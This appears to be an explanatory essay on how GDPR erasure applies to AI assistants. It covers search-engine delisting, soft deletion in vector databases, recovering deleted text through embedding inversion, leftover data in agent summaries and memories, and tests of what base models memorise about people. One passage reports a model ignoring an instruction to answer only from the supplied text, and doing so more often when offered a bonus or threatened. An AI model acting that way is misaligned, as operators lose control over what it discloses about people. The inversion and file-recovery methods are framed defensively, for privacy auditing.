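On a broad reading of the delisting precedent, a controller complies with Article 17 once the harmful kind of access ends, whatever data it still holds. On a narrower reading, the right applies to each use of the data separately. The person has a ground against the name search but not against the rest of the index, so removing the result from name searches stops everything the ground covers. The Court has not explicitly chosen between these readings, but the narrower one fits better because it explains the robots.txt example and matches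 the emphasis in *GC and Others* on responsibility for the listing alone. If it is right, delisting shows that a controller may keep data for a separate use that is still lawful, not that hiding data is a form of erasure.

### Comparing a search index with a retrieval store

Deletion from a retrieval store goes further than delisting in some ways, but it can fail in a way that delisting cannot.

| | Delisting by a search engine | Deletion from a retrieval store |
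|---|---|---|
| Search on the person's name | No longer shows the page | Cannot retrieve the text |
| Search on other words | May still show the page | Cannot retrieve the text |
| Operator's own copy | Stays in the index and cache | Gone, if the operator also removes copies and derivatives |
| Original source | Stays online | Stays wherever it was |
| Answer without a source document | Does not arise with a plain list of links | Possible if the base model memorised the fact |

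The comparison works best for the newspaper article about Anna's dismissal, if her former employer rents its model from a developer that alone controls the weights. The store, the newspaper's website and the model then have three different controllers. By the logic of *Google Spain*, Anna can ask the employer directly, and it cannot require her to approach the newspaper or the developer first. The article can also stay on the newspaper's website without making the employer's deletion incomplete. The harm is similar too, since a colleague who types her name into the assistant gets a convenient summary of what it can find about her.

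A retrieval store differs less from a search engine than it seems to, even though it contains the text of documents and not just links to them. A search engine's cache also contains text, and the EDPB says in a footnote that it counts web archives such as archive.org, which keep whole pages, as search engine providers. However, the EDPB limits the guidelines to search engines, so applying them to a company's internal assistant is an extrapolation.

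The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for the employer. After a successful delisting, a search on Costeja González's name no longer leads to the auction notice. If the base model has memorised the article about Anna, a colleague who asks about her may still learn of the dismissal from the employer's own assistant. The employer would not have prevented or even seriously discouraged the access that *Google v CNIL* was concerned with. After delisting, the controller may keep the data in its memory but must stop returning the same result under the same name. The precedent therefore gives more support to an output filter that blocks answers about Anna than to a store deletion that leaves those answers unchanged.

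The EDPB also assumed in 2020 that search engines "do not produce or present information". That was a reasonable description of a list of links, but an assistant writes its own text. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) reports on a ruling that held Google liable for claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results. The ruling concerns liability for a claim rather than a duty to erase, but it makes it harder for an operator to argue that a generated answer merely points to someone else's page.

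### Does deleting from the store imitate forgetting?

Vilella and Ruffo (2025) make a technical version of the argument for the retrieval store in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*, an introduction to search technology for non-experts. They describe de-indexing as a way of making information less visible, which is useful because removing a document from the web entirely is often not feasible. They then discuss machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never encountered certain data. This is difficult, and models tend to retain knowledge even after attempts to remove it. RAG seems to avoid this problem because an operator can delete data from the external store at once, without retraining the model. Vilella and Ruffo write that this "effectively simulates unlearning" because future queries will not retrieve the data or rely on them.

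Vilella and Ruffo are right about retrieval, which is all that matters for the manager's note because the base model never trained on it. For the newspaper article, the claim that future queries won't rely on the data is too strong, since they acknowledge that the model also draws on its existing knowledge. They ran no experiment to measure how often the model answers from that knowledge after a deletion, and they do not analyse whether the weights contain personal data. Their argument shows that the store is easy to change, which is a good reason to keep personal data there and out of the training text, but it does not show that an LLM will stop producing a fact it has already learned.

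They also warn that if a search engine de-indexes the documents connecting a Mr Smith with a court case, his association with some other matter may become stronger, and he might like that even less. This is plausible for search results. Once Anna's employer deletes the article, the assistant might retrieve an old email full of rumours about her instead. Vilella and Ruffo also suggest that relationships in the embedding space itself would shift. That wouldn't happen with a frozen embedding model, since each remaining document keeps the same list of numbers. The relationships would shift only with a new embedding model, trained without the deleted documents.

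### When one company holds both, or should never have held the data

The comparison with delisting is much weaker if the same company controls the store and the weights, as when a developer runs its own assistant, because no separate publisher holds a copy that the request doesn't cover. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) notes that a search engine can remove unwanted information by deleting an index entry, but an LLM's weights contain no such entry. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people can, in some circumstances, demand erasure inside the model under Article 17. It concedes that retraining is often impossible in practice, as the energy alone can cost several million dollars, and that unlearning methods were not ready for use.

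A developer can fairly reply that common control can't be decisive on its own, because Google also holds both the list of results and the index behind it, and regulators let it keep the index. But Google is allowed to keep the entry because that page is still useful in other, lawful searches. The developer needs the weights for many other tasks, but it would struggle to name one that depends on storing why Anna lost her job. Its real difficulty is that it cannot easily separate that fact from everything else in the weights, which is a technical limit rather than a purpose for keeping the fact.

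Capability has some legal weight. In *Google Spain* the Court required a search engine to comply "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and in *GC and Others* it used the same idea to explain why duties concerning sensitive data begin only with a request. A developer could cite this to argue that it need not screen all its training text in advance. It is less clear that the phrase would excuse a developer from acting on a valid request, since Google could always remove a link and the Court never had to decide what happens when a controller cannot comply.

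Delisting gives even less support to a controller that should not have held the data in the first place. The EDPB's guidelines treat processing as unlawful if the search engine cannot show a legal basis for it, or if the processing breaches another legal requirement, such as a court order against listing the information. The EDPB still calls the remedy delisting in these cases, so an unlawful listing does not automatically require the search engine to delete the entry from its index. But if the storage itself was unlawful, no lawful use remains to justify keeping the entry. The robots.txt example supports the same conclusion. Many publishers now use that file to keep AI crawlers out. If the newspaper did so and the developer collected the article anyway, Anna could argue by analogy that the developer owes her full erasure, although a web address is far easier to remove than a fact in the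 model's weights.

The manager's note is the clearest case because the employer created it and put it in the store, so there is no outside publisher, and the public has no interest in finding it. Hiding the note only from searches on Anna's name would not work well, because embedding search matches meaning as well as words. A colleague could ask about "arguments in the sales team", retrieve the note and know who it was about. If the employer had no legal basis for putting HR files in the assistant, nothing in the delisting cases would allow it to keep the note there and hide it with a flag.

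## What is left in the retrieval store after a delete command

When Anna's employer tries to erase her HR note, its software sends a delete command, the database confirms it, and searches stop finding the note. But many vector databases only flag the record as deleted and leave the data on disk, which engineers call soft deletion. The employer may therefore believe it has erased a note that it has only hidden.

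### Why databases mark records instead of removing them

Comparing a question with every embedding in a large store would be slow, so vector databases use an index that finds close matches after checking only some of them. The most common design is HNSW ("hierarchical navigable small world"), a graph that links each embedding to a limited number of similar ones. The bottom layer of the graph contains every embedding, and each layer above it contains fewer. A search starts at the top, follows links to embeddings closer to the question, and moves down a layer when it can't get any closer.

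These links make it awkward to remove anything, because searches for unrelated documents may pass through the embedding of Anna's note. According to *MERIT* (2026), a paper on faster deletion, the software has to find every embedding that links to the deleted one, cut those links, and reconnect the neighbours so that searches can still get through. Marking the record as invalid, by contrast, takes almost no time.

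Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, express soft deletion as a small change to the search:

$$\text{results} = \text{SEARCH}(q, P, N) \setminus F$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $P$ the stored embeddings, $N$ the links between them and $F$ the list of flagged records, which the software drops from the results. Deleting Anna's note adds one entry to $F$ and leaves $P$ and $N$ unchanged. The software could instead remove the note's embedding and its links from the graph, or build a new graph from the remaining embeddings.

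In tests by Yamashita and colleagues, marking records as deleted was the fastest method, but search accuracy fell as they repeatedly deleted and added records. A rebuild restored it. For systems that need high accuracy, they suggest marking records until the results are about to become too poor, then rebuilding. When Anna's data disappear would then depend on search quality and not on her request, and if few documents change, the rebuild may never happen, even though this is a sensible way to maintain a search engine.

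Products handle the clean-up differently. Oracle's *hnsw repopulation* describes an index that rebuilds itself once changes pass a certain percentage. Pinecone reports that it clears out superseded files every four hours and does a broader clean-up each week. In ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, an administrator has to run a command to rebuild the index, according to the Chroma Cookbook. ChromaDB also has a command that shrinks its files, but users don't need to run it regularly, according to Chroma's *Vacuum*. That may be good advice for managing disk space, but an operator with erasure requests also has reason to clear out leftover data.

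### Deleted embeddings on disk

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, June 2026) examines what remains on disk after deletion. The researchers put 5,000 embedded Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and tried to delete 500. In ChromaDB, requests for deleted records returned nothing, but the database's folder was as large as before, and the index file still contained all 500 embeddings, practically identical to the originals.

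They write that they confirmed the problem in all three systems, which overstates their results. The index they used in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function and returned an error when they tried to remove anything. They couldn't read the file format of Weaviate, a vector database, and inferred that the embeddings were still there because disk use had grown from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes.

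High disk use after a deletion is only weak evidence that the deleted data remains. The Weaviate forum thread *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup* includes a log from January 2025 in which the software finished clearing 162,375 deletion markers from the index, but the user saw no fall in disk use. In *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, another user, afstkla, deleted over half of the objects and still saw no fall more than two days later, although a reply had said that compaction, which later tidies the files, should free the space. The files still taking up space may or may not have contained the old embeddings. ChromaDB is the only one of the three systems in which Chakraborttii and colleagues showed data surviving a successful delete command.

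### From numbers back to text

People can't read an embedding directly, but an inversion model can sometimes turn one back into text. It generates a text, compares that text's embedding with the target, and revises the text to bring the two embeddings closer. Chakraborttii and colleagues used a published inversion model, Vec2Text, mostly without further training. Their results depended heavily on the kind of text.

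| Deleted records | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places, 44.7% of affiliations such as nationality, 6.2% of organisations |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 49.9% of surnames, 73.4% of genders, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing: an overlap score below 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match |

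Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. Guessing would get roughly half of the genders right. The overlap score on ordinary Wikipedia articles was 0.207, but it was still about 0.073 in another experiment, where the researchers added so much noise to the embeddings that they no longer resembled the originals. The inversion model writes fluent, generic sentences that share some words with almost any article. The most convincing result comes from the 50 most distinctive deleted records, which mentioned names or places found nowhere in the remaining data. The researchers recovered such details from nine of them.

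An attacker needs access to the storage itself, for example through an administrator's access, a badly configured cloud account or a stolen backup. They also need an inversion model that suits both the text and the embedding model. Vec2Text was trained on Wikipedia-style text, which helps to explain why it did well on biographies and badly on doctors' shorthand. With extra training on medical text and a different decoding method, the score on the intensive-care notes rose to 0.232, but only for a subset of records that the researchers retained. The score on embeddings from OpenAI was 0.020.

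That last figure is hard to reconcile with their claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. To support the claim, they used three other embedding models to measure how similar their already reconstructed text was to the original. They did not invert those models' embeddings, so the test does not show that the attack transfers.

A manager's note in ordinary English is closer to a biography than to intensive-care shorthand, so an intruder with the index file might recover parts of it if a good inversion model exists for the company's embedding model. Someone who already suspects what the note contains would not need to invert the embedding. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets in conversations, soft-deleted them, and compared the embeddings still in the store with each true sentence and 99 near-identical decoys.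 The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the 35 secrets. A curious administrator could test a guess about Anna's quarrel in a similar way.

Inversion may not be necessary. In the same experiment, the raw database files still contained the exact wording of all 35 secrets. The researchers had stored the text in SQLite, widely used database software that leaves deleted rows in unused parts of the file until something overwrites them. ChromaDB also uses SQLite. If the employer's vector database kept the text of Anna's note next to its embedding, an ordinary file-recovery tool might be enough to read it.

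Readable text of that kind is plainly still personal data. It is less clear whether a leftover embedding alone is, because an intruder can currently recover very little from the embeddings of some kinds of text. Even so, an employer with no further use for the embedding would have trouble justifying keeping it.

Chakraborttii and colleagues are wrong to say that erasure must be "verifiable and irreversible" and must reach back-ups. They cite the EDPB's Guidelines 5/2019, which concern delisting by search engines and normally let a search engine keep the delisted page in its index and cache, so they are an odd source for a rule against hidden leftovers. The Austrian authority held in 2018 that erasure need not be completely irreversible, and the EDPB tolerates some leftover data in back-ups. A simpler and stronger argument is that storage is processing, so an employer with the note's text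 on disk is still processing Anna's data. Under Article 5(2), the employer must be able to show that it isn't keeping those data longer than it needs to.

### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a deletion request arrives. Without the key, the data on disk look like random numbers. In their tests, this reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. If the key is gone, this would probably satisfy the Austrian standard, since nobody could restore the link to Anna without disproportionate effort. But if the system stores its keys in SQLite, a deleted key can remain in the file just as deleted text does, so the researchers recommend keeping keys on separate, protected hardware.

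The method can't help with unencrypted copies made earlier. The researchers count a full rebuild of the index as a failure for this reason, but the same objection applies to their own proposal. If the company rebuilds the index without Anna's note and destroys the old file, the embedding is gone from the live system. Encryption has an advantage for back-ups only if they never contained the unencrypted embeddings, because destroying one key then makes every old copy unreadable.

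The design gives each user a key, which suits an app where people store data about themselves. But Anna's manager uploaded the HR note, so the key would be his, and destroying it would make his other documents unreadable unless the system first re-encrypted them with a new key. An HR store would need a key for each document, or for each person the documents are about. The system also issues a signed record that it has replaced a key, which might be useful to an inspector but can't prove that nobody kept a copy.

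### Does a deleted record leave an echo?

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, August 2026), which shares an author with *Ghost Vectors*, makes the stronger claim that a deleted record leaves a trace that someone can detect just by asking questions, with no access to the disk.

The researchers filled a ChromaDB store with 500 invented personal records, 18 of them targets for deletion. For each target, they found a query that ranked it first and recorded the top five results. They then deleted the target, repeated the query and measured "drift", the distance the average of the five embeddings had moved. Across 54 comparisons from three random set-ups, the median drift was 0.1522. When they instead deleted another record from the same cluster, the median was 0.0412. Deleting the target caused the larger drift in 53 of the 54 pairs. They conclude that the deleted record's old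 links still distort the graph and influence what the system retrieves.

The measurements don't support that conclusion, as their own worked example shows. Take three results with the embeddings (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1), which average (0.800, 0.233). Someone deletes (0.9, 0.2), and the next best match, (0.5, 0.6), takes its place. The average moves to (0.667, 0.367), a drift of about 0.19. The researchers attribute this to the deleted record's links, but no links appear in the calculation. A search that compared the question with every record in a plain list would give the same figure. In general, if one result $x$ disappears, $r$ replaces it and the other results stay the same, then

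$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert x - r \rVert}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of results. With five results, a drift of 0.1522 means that the deleted record and its replacement were about 0.76 apart, an unremarkable distance between two different records on a similar subject.

If the store had never held (0.9, 0.2), the results would be (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6), exactly as they are after the deletion. The relevant comparison, as in the formal definition of deletion, is between a store that deleted the record and one that never had it, and here the difference is zero. Mukkuzhi and colleagues also define "semantic erasure" this way, but they measure the change from before deletion to after it.

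The control doesn't solve the problem, because the control records always came from outside the top five results. Removing the top result has to change the list, while removing a record that wasn't on it should normally leave it unchanged. Any delete command that works would therefore give a lopsided score like 53 out of 54.

The researchers also rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records and again measured a drift of 0.1522. They take this to mean that even a rebuild can't remove the trace. But apart from random choices during construction, an index built only from the remaining records is the same as if nobody had ever stored the target. If it shows the same drift, that drift is not a trace of the deleted record. The researchers report that their proposed repair of the graph's links cuts the drift to 0.0012, which is hard to understand, since the target would still be missing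 from the results.

The control figure of 0.0412 deserves a follow-up. It would have been zero in an exact search, so old links may have affected which results came back. Comparing the store with an otherwise identical one that never held the record would test this, and such a store is easy to build when the records are invented. Even if the effect is real, an observer could learn very little about Anna from a small change in which other documents appear.

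### Summaries, logs and memories

The more serious leftovers are in readable text that the system wrote itself. Suppose a director asks the assistant for an overview of problems in the sales team. The assistant retrieves Anna's note, mentions the quarrel in its overview and saves the overview. If the note is then deleted, the saved overview still mentions the quarrel.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that keep information between sessions. By their count, 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored information and only 66 with forgetting it. A fact that a user asks such an agent to forget may survive in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, memories shared between agents, and procedures the agent has saved for reuse. Forgetting often means only that an old record is ranked lower, so the right query can still retrieve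 it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every old version of a memory for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. If a person asks for erasure, this design hides the old data without deleting it.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that *Ghost Echoes* lacks, between an agent that had received a secret code and one that never had. The first agent saved a summary of its records before a delete command removed the original record. A single question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases from the first agent and in none from the second. The summary was the text of the records joined together, which made recovery easy. In a harder test, no complete copy of the code survived, only its three parts in separate records along with a public rule for combining them. Three models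 still reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, but their test system had a complete list of those summaries, which a real company may not have.

Destroying keys doesn't solve this problem by itself. In a larger run, Ameur and colleagues had a language model write summaries and facts from ten long conversations that contained 71 planted secrets. They then deleted the messages with the secrets and searched everything an intruder could obtain. After soft deletion, they recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When they destroyed the deleted messages' keys, using a scheme modelled on the one in *Ghost Vectors*, they still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into summaries with their own keys. They also found that mem0, a popular open-source memory tool, saves a memory's old text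 in a history table when it deletes the memory.

Their solution computes the key of each summary from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key of Anna's note would then make every text derived from it unreadable, even if nobody knew where those texts were, and in their tests they recovered none of the secrets. The drawback is that it also destroys summaries that never mentioned her. If users delete a random share $p$ of the sources, a summary based on $f$ sources survives with probability

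$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary of a hundred has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived texts when the model summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining messages restored the quality of its answers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) recommends the same approach for chat assistants, along with a record of which messages each summary came from.

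### Deleting Anna's HR note

For the employer, a complete deletion from the store involves more than one command, and the order matters.

1. **Trace the note before deleting it.** The note's identifier should lead to its chunks, embeddings, generated questions, group summaries and any entry in a graph of people. Once the note is gone, those connections may be gone too. Someone should also search for the quarrel in other words, because an email about it would survive every step below.
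2. **Remove the text.** This covers the copy of the note in the store and all its chunks, including overlapping ones. The database then needs compacting so that the deleted rows don't stay in unused parts of the file.
3. **Remove the embeddings.** The company can rebuild the index and destroy the old file, or destroy the key if it encrypted the note separately. A rebuild took just over two seconds in the *Ghost Vectors* tests, so an office-sized store has little excuse for waiting months.
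4. **Rewrite whatever used the note.** The assistant can regenerate summaries from the remaining documents. Saved memories and cached answers about the quarrel have to go.
5. **Deal with logs and back-ups.** Chat logs that quote the note need deleting or a separate justification. Back-ups follow the EDPB's approach of repeating the deletion after a restore.

Whether to erase the original in the HR file is a separate question, because the employer may have a reason to keep it there that doesn't apply to the assistant's copy.

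Asking the assistant about Anna is a useful check, but someone has to read the full replies. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program sometimes recorded a failure when the model had revealed the code in an unexpected format. Even if the assistant reveals nothing, the data may still be on the disk, as the ChromaDB experiment showed. Searching the raw files for an unusual phrase from the note can find leftover text, but not an embedding or a paraphrase. For those, the company has to check that each item on its list from the first step is gone.

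## What the base model can still say once the stored text is gone

Suppose Anna's employer has followed all those steps and nothing about her remains in the retrieval store. A colleague may still be able to get the story of her dismissal out of the assistant, depending on whether the weights encode the newspaper article and what the model writes when the search finds nothing relevant.

### Testing whether a model links a person to a fact

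Nobody can look a person up in a model's weights, so *What Should LLMs Forget?*, by Dimitri Staufer, tests facts one at a time. Each fact consists of a person, a property and a value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris).

Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem from Wikidata, a free database of facts. It covers 243 properties, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions, with over 5,000 sentence templates. For each property it supplies 100 values that belong to other people. The test takes a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", replaces Paris with other people's birthplaces, and checks which version the model rates as most probable. It repeats this with ten paraphrases, because small changes in wording can change the result.

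The basic measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives a sentence a high probability:

$$\text{NLL}(h, v) = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is each token in turn and $w_{<t}$ the tokens before it. On its own this would favour common values, since "Paris" is a likely birthplace for almost anyone. Staufer corrects for that with a generic subject $h_0$ ("This person") and with scrambled versions $\tilde h$ of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe":

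$$s(h,v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

He sets $\alpha = 1$, and the generic subject then cancels out:

$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big] - \text{NLL}(h,v)$$

The score measures how much more probable the sentence is with the real name than with a scrambled one. If "Jane Doe's profession is biologist" had an NLL of 8 and the scrambled versions averaged 10 (invented figures), the score would be 2, meaning the sentence is about seven times as probable with the real name. Staufer counts a fact as memorised when a true value scores higher than all the false ones, and measures the strength of the association by how far ahead the true value is.

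Some of what the test counts as memorised, especially citizenship and language, may be inference from the name. A model that had never encountered a particular Giuseppe Rossi could still link his name with Italian citizenship. Comparing against a version with scrambled letters doesn't fully correct for this, because scrambling removes much of the cue.

Staufer tested 15 models on the occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship of 200 people. Half had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. Every model did better on the well-known group. LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, scored 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for the others. Model size had a less regular effect, as the results for the lesser-known group show. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts, in millions or billions.

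| Model | Memorisation rate, lesser-known people | People with nothing memorised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.9% | 46 |

The smallest model had the lowest memorisation rate, but beyond a few billion parameters the rate did not reliably rise with size. The associations kept getting stronger, from 2.73 standard deviations in the smallest Pythia to 3.77 in the largest LLaMA. Mistral Small did not fit the pattern, and Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered or deduplicated the training text. If so, how a developer prepares the data can matter more than model size.

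It isn't entirely clear what the percentages count. Staufer describes them as the share of phrasings that put the true value first, but also says a fact doesn't count if any phrasing fails. The first reading fits the table better. If all eleven phrasings had to work, 22.4% of five facts would be about one fact per person, and far more than three people in a hundred would probably have none. When Staufer instead counted a fact as memorised if any phrasing worked, the rate for well-known people in LLaMA 3.1 8B rose above 80% for every property. That count fits Anna's problem better, since a curious colleague needs only one question to work.

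### People without a Wikipedia page

Even Staufer's lesser-known people are in Wikidata, but Anna presumably isn't. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) notes that training text from the web contains millions of instances of personal information. Private people therefore certainly appear in it, but it is harder to establish whether a model retains anything about them.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o, now an old model, associated with their names. The participants chose from 50 features and judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct. Accuracy was at least 60% for 11 features, including gender (94.4%), native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%). The model did worst on height, weight and date of birth.

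These figures probably overstate what GPT-4o had learned about the participants. Its interface only gives probabilities for text the model generates, so the researchers had it complete words from their first two characters, using the true answer's first two characters and 20 random pairs. If someone's eyes are blue, one of the prompts is "eye color is bl", which most people could complete without knowing the person. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't just guessing the most common answer, because it also did well on rarer traits such as blue eyes, but the hint could explain that too. It would also explain the poor results for height and weight, where random digits produce plausible answers as easily as the true ones. The researchers do correct for what the model would answer about a generic person, which should remove some of the effect.

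Accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. The hint was present in both groups, so this gap is better evidence of memorisation. The choice of features still confounds the comparison, because gender is both easy to guess and usually online.

Measuring what training on a text adds requires a comparison model trained without it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but inserted extra documents into one model's training data. These included made-up biographies with details such as a birthplace, university and email address, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. This setup is very close to the two-world comparison in the formal definition of deletion.

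With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy, provided the prompt contained the rest of the biography up to that point. Given only the name, it did much worse. Three other results bear on Anna's article:

- **Dilution.** When the researchers trained on five times as much text, the same number of copies left a weaker trace.
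- **Timing.** In a smaller model, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had disappeared from the final model, while those in the last quarter were easier to extract than usual.
- **Rewording.** At high levels of repetition, a model trained on paraphrases of a biography answered name-only questions better than one trained on identical copies.

A single article in a local paper is therefore unlikely to leave much in the base model. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble corpus, so if only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in that corpus would correspond to about 2,400 in Llama 3's. The actual number needed for memorisation is probably lower, because larger models memorise after fewer repetitions. The risk rises if dozens of websites rewrote the story, as often happens with news.

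Adding facts about the person to the prompt lowered the scores in WikiMem but raised them in Hubble. This is probably because the Hubble prompts reproduced the start of a training document, while the WikiMem prompts strung together facts in wording the model had probably never seen. Older open models are also sensitive to exact text. According to *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), GPT-J completed 16% of email addresses and 4% of phone numbers correctly when prompted with text from its training data, and a smaller model leaked almost twice as many addresses with 200-token prompts as with 50-token ones. But someone who can paste in the opening of the article about Anna already has the article. More realistically, a colleague would type her name and the company's, and the evidence points to much lower rates for prompts like that.

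### What happens when the search finds nothing

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats a RAG answer as a contest between learned and retrieved knowledge, and estimates the pull of each by running the model with and without the retrieved text. In a simplified form, the support for an answer $y$ is

$$\text{support}(y) = \lambda\, s_{\text{param}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{ctx}}(y)$$

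where $s_{\text{param}}$ is the support from the weights, $s_{\text{ctx}}$ the support from the retrieved text, and $\lambda$ the relative pull of the weights, which is larger for well-known facts. Deleting the article means that the retrieved chunks no longer favour any particular account of Anna's departure. The $s_{\text{ctx}}$ term becomes about equal for all of them, and $s_{\text{param}}$ decides between them even if $\lambda$ is small. This is how deletion can bring a learned answer back. "I can't find anything about that" is also a possible answer, though, and the operator's instructions can make it much more likely.

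Real models don't add up two numbers like this. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the components promoting retrieved or remembered answers can switch roles when the degree of conflict between those answers changes slightly. An operator therefore can't count on finding one component to turn off.

Most experiments have tested retrieved text that contradicts what the model learned, and their results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models still gave the learned answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages written to support a false answer, models gave the false answer 96% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory text lowered performance even when models were instructed to rely on the text alone.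 *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that models sometimes ignore the retrieved text or blend it inconsistently with what they learned.

Deletion creates a different situation, in which the text lacks the relevant information instead of contradicting the model. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested both situations in October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 public figures, and asked the models for each person's occupation, age bracket and country. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if the information wasn't there. As a control, they repeated each text with other names, including invented ones.

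When the text contradicted the public figure's real details, none of the models answered from memory in the main experiment. When the text didn't give the person's occupation, age bracket or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never filled in these details for the invented names. Told only that "Sheryl Crow" liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, it gave her occupation as entertainment. Of the 359 details it supplied for the famous names, 354 were true of the famous person.

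For an operator, this suggests that adding a correction to the store controls the answer better than leaving a gap. The prompt also has a large effect. A promised bonus for giving a specific answer raised Luna's rate for occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%, and a threat to remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7%. Telling an office assistant always to be helpful might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested that. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name reduced the rate to zero, but it didn't change the weights, so it is closer to an output control than to erasure.

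Anna is far less famous than Sheryl Crow. Even among the public figures, the effect on occupation was 30.7 percentage points for those with sustained public attention and 7.3 for those whose page views had spiked in a single month. The effect would probably be well below 7.3 points for someone who was briefly in a local newspaper.

### A before-and-after test for Anna

Her employer could measure the effect of the deletion by asking the same questions in three conditions: with the article in the store, after deleting it, and with a model never exposed to it. Suppose the article says she was dismissed for copying a customer list. The employer writes 20 versions of "Why did Anna leave?" and asks each one ten times in fresh conversations, for 200 answers per condition. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

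| Condition | Answers saying she was dismissed | Answers giving the reason in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 97% | 95% |
| After deletion | 34% | 12% |
| Model that never saw the article | 21% | 0% |

The drop from 95% to 12% shows that most answers had depended on the store. It does not follow that the remaining 34% in the middle column come from memory, because a model that knows nothing about Anna also says "dismissed" a fifth of the time. There aren't many ways to leave a job. The estimate of recall is

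$$\text{recall} \approx r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{never}}$$

which gives 13 points for the dismissal and 12 for the reason. The reason is much better evidence, since a model is unlikely to hit on a customer list by chance. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, make the same point about full dates of birth, where a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right.

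Someone also has to read the wrong answers. If the assistant wrongly says Anna left because of theft, that could hurt her more than the truth. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts claims about a person into those the supplied facts state, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. Anna's test can use these categories plus one for specific, correct details that appear in none of the retrieved text. A person should do the sorting because, according to the paper's subtitle, models' self-monitoring misleads.

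The company has to rule out other sources. The article is still on the newspaper's website, so an assistant with web search could find it again. The company should also repeat the questions with retrieval switched off. If the reason still appears, it can't have come from an overlooked email in the store.

The hardest part is the model that never saw the article. The employer can't train one, and even a developer would rarely retrain a large model to settle one request. There are some substitutes, none of them perfect:

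- an earlier model from the same developer, whose training data ended before the newspaper published the article, though it will differ in other ways too;
- the same model with similar names, as in Wang and Song's experiment, where the controls shared the first name or the surname, differed by one letter, or were invented;
- the same model with a question about the quarrel in the manager's note, which it can't have learned because the note never left the company.

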